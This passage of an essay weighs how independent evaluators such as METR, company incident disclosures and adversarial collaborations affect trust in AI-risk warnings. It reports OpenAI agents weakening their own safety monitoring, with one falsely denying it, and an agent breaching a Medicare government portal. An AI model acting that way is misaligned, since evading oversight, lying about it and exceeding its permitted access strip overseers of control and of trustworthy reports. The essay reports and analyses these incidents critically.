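Writing for the French technology site Clubic, Boero (2026) emphasized Anthropic's lack of a veto, telling readers in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company wouldn't be able to silence the evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) put more weight on Anthropic's power to require redactions.

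On November 5, METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

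Earlier that year METR had run a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators with deeper access may see more secrets, and so have to leave out more of the evidence that convinced them.

METR had negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. This partly solves a problem Milgrom identified, that buyers can't tell whether a silent salesman is hiding something. Readers of METR's report know that evidence is missing, and METR listed the important items it could and couldn't discuss. They needn't assume the worst about the missing evidence, since METR saw it before reaching its conclusions. But they have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR acknowledged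 that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Who trusts the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it gives. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that a bank can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees.

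Anthropic's test of independence requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. The test does not cover friendships. Gyges pointed out that accountants would have to withdraw from an audit if they had close personal relationships with the people they were auditing.

Doubts about METR's independence make its reports less valuable, but not worthless. Suppose a listener thinks a system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and then hears that it is safe. The calculation below uses the candid source and the nearly always reassuring company from the earlier examples.

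| Who says the system is safe | Listener's new estimate of danger |
|---|---|
| The company | 9.1% |
| An evaluator who is equally likely to be candid or as biased as the company | 5.5% |
| An evaluator known to be candid | 1.2% |

The suspect evaluator's reassurance still lowers the estimate about five times as much as the company's does. Evaluators can also earn trust by disagreeing with the company. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models had posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

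An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would have had little reason to publish either criticism. But the November disagreement was mild, and an evaluator that wanted to look independent might publish a disagreement that mild. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If another group can repeat a test, the public doesn't have to rely on METR alone. OpenAI's use of four assessors could help in the same way if they examine the same questions and don't share the same blind spots.

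Quinnipiac's poll found that most Americans want outside checks, but it doesn't show whether a reassuring report from METR would make them trust Anthropic more. No study of these arrangements appears to have tested that.

### Companies that report their own failures

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Four days later, it described two more embarrassing cases. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and that one had falsely denied it. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

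A company has obvious reasons to hide such failures, so listeners should find its reports of them more believable than its reports of successful tests. Reports of failures are also much easier to check than a forecast of extinction, because someone can examine the logs or ask the victim. They show that the failures happened and that OpenAI was willing to admit some of them.

They don't show how many failures OpenAI left out, or how often its agents misbehave. Nineteen cases would be alarming in a thousand tasks, but perhaps not in a billion. OpenAI also chose when to tell people. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, but the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident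 "completely unacceptable."

If OpenAI kept some trust by being open, as Eiser and White's results suggest, a three-month delay may have reduced that benefit. Engagious didn't report whether participants in its dial tests thought better or worse of OpenAI for disclosing the Hugging Face incident. An admission may help convince people that the danger is real without improving their opinion of the company.

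Embedded evaluators could make these disclosures more convincing. Amodei's proposal would have them report incidents, so they could say whether a company's list was complete. If they confirmed that it was, a month without new cases would suggest that nothing had happened, whereas at present it could also mean that nobody told the public.

### Opponents who look for the source of their disagreement

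Psychologists sometimes ask opponents to design a study together, a method called adversarial collaboration. One such study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median estimate was 20 percent in the worried group, who were experts, and 0.12 percent among the skeptics, who were mostly superforecasters.

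The participants discussed their reasons and looked for "cruxes," questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about the longer-term danger. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

Neither group moved far toward the other. Even resolving that leading crux would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average, or one percentage point out of 20. Raising a 0.12 percent estimate to 20 percent takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200, so the gap is larger than it looks. Two independent alarms from the candid source in the earlier examples would raise a typical skeptic's estimate to only about 9 percent.

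The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The skeptics gave a median estimate of 30 percent, and the worried group 40 percent, that AI would cause human extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and how suddenly such harm could occur.

The study's participants had heard the other side's arguments at length and still disagreed. This weakens one common explanation of the disagreement, that each side has heard only its own arguments. It also makes it harder to dismiss either group as uninformed, but it doesn't help a listener decide which group is right.

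In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), experts and superforecasters gave similar median dates, 2050 and 2047, for AI that beats top professionals at nearly all mainly non-physical work, assuming it happens this century. The panel and question differed from those in 2024, so this isn't evidence that the earlier groups have converged. But the similar dates suggest that people can roughly agree on when powerful AI will arrive and still disagree about whether it will be deadly.

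### A statement both sides could sign

In November 2025, two rival groups of writers tried a less formal method when they jointly published a list of points on which they all agreed in the magazine *Asterisk*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had written *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay arguing that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did.

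Each side accepted points that its critics might not have expected. The *AI 2027* group agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it reached much greater, broadly human-like abilities, which they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI might not arrive in the 2020s. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if it came soon, and that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human intentions. Both sides wanted more transparency and auditing, and thought that AI shouldn't control critical systems but that its spread through the economy was generally good.

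The authors still disagreed about how fast AI would transform the world. The word "if" in their statement hides some of this disagreement, because people who think strong AGI is decades away can still agree that it would be extraordinary if it arrived soon. The statement also lists only points on which the authors agreed, so someone who read nothing else could underestimate how much they disagree.

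Agreement on present problems is more useful. A listener who suspects Kokotajlo of exaggerating should give more weight to the claim that alignment is unsolved after learning that Narayanan and Kapoor accept it too. Their agreement supports outside audits more directly than a ban on superintelligence, which was not among the shared points. Neither the 2024 study nor the joint statement included a test of how the public responded.

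### Ranking the remedies

All of these methods have some logic behind them, but none has a measured effect on public trust in people who warn about AI. They can only be ranked by the evidence from other subjects, strongest first:

1. **Unexpected speakers.** Experiments with campaign speeches and political news, along with research on newspaper endorsements, suggest that surprising speakers are often more persuasive. These studies tested individual speakers and newspapers, so the case for long lists of unlikely allies is weaker.
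2. **Admitting failures.** Eiser and White's results favor openness, but their main test was small and used an imaginary plant.
3. **Resigning at a personal cost.** Speakers who argue against their own interests tend to seem more honest. Applying that result to a resignation is an inference, and Coxon's case shows that critics can accept a speaker's sincerity and still reject the warning.
4. **Independent evaluators.** There is a good theoretical case that listeners should believe a candid evaluator more than the company it examines. Whether they do is unknown, and many have probably never heard of METR.
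5. **Adversarial collaborations and joint statements.** There is only a rationale for expecting these to increase public trust. The 2024 study measured opinions among its own participants, and those hardly changed.

Ranking the methods by how much they help a listener find out whether an AI system is dangerous would change this order. Evaluators would come near the top because they can examine evidence that the company won't publish, while even the most surprising list of signatories adds no new evidence about the system.
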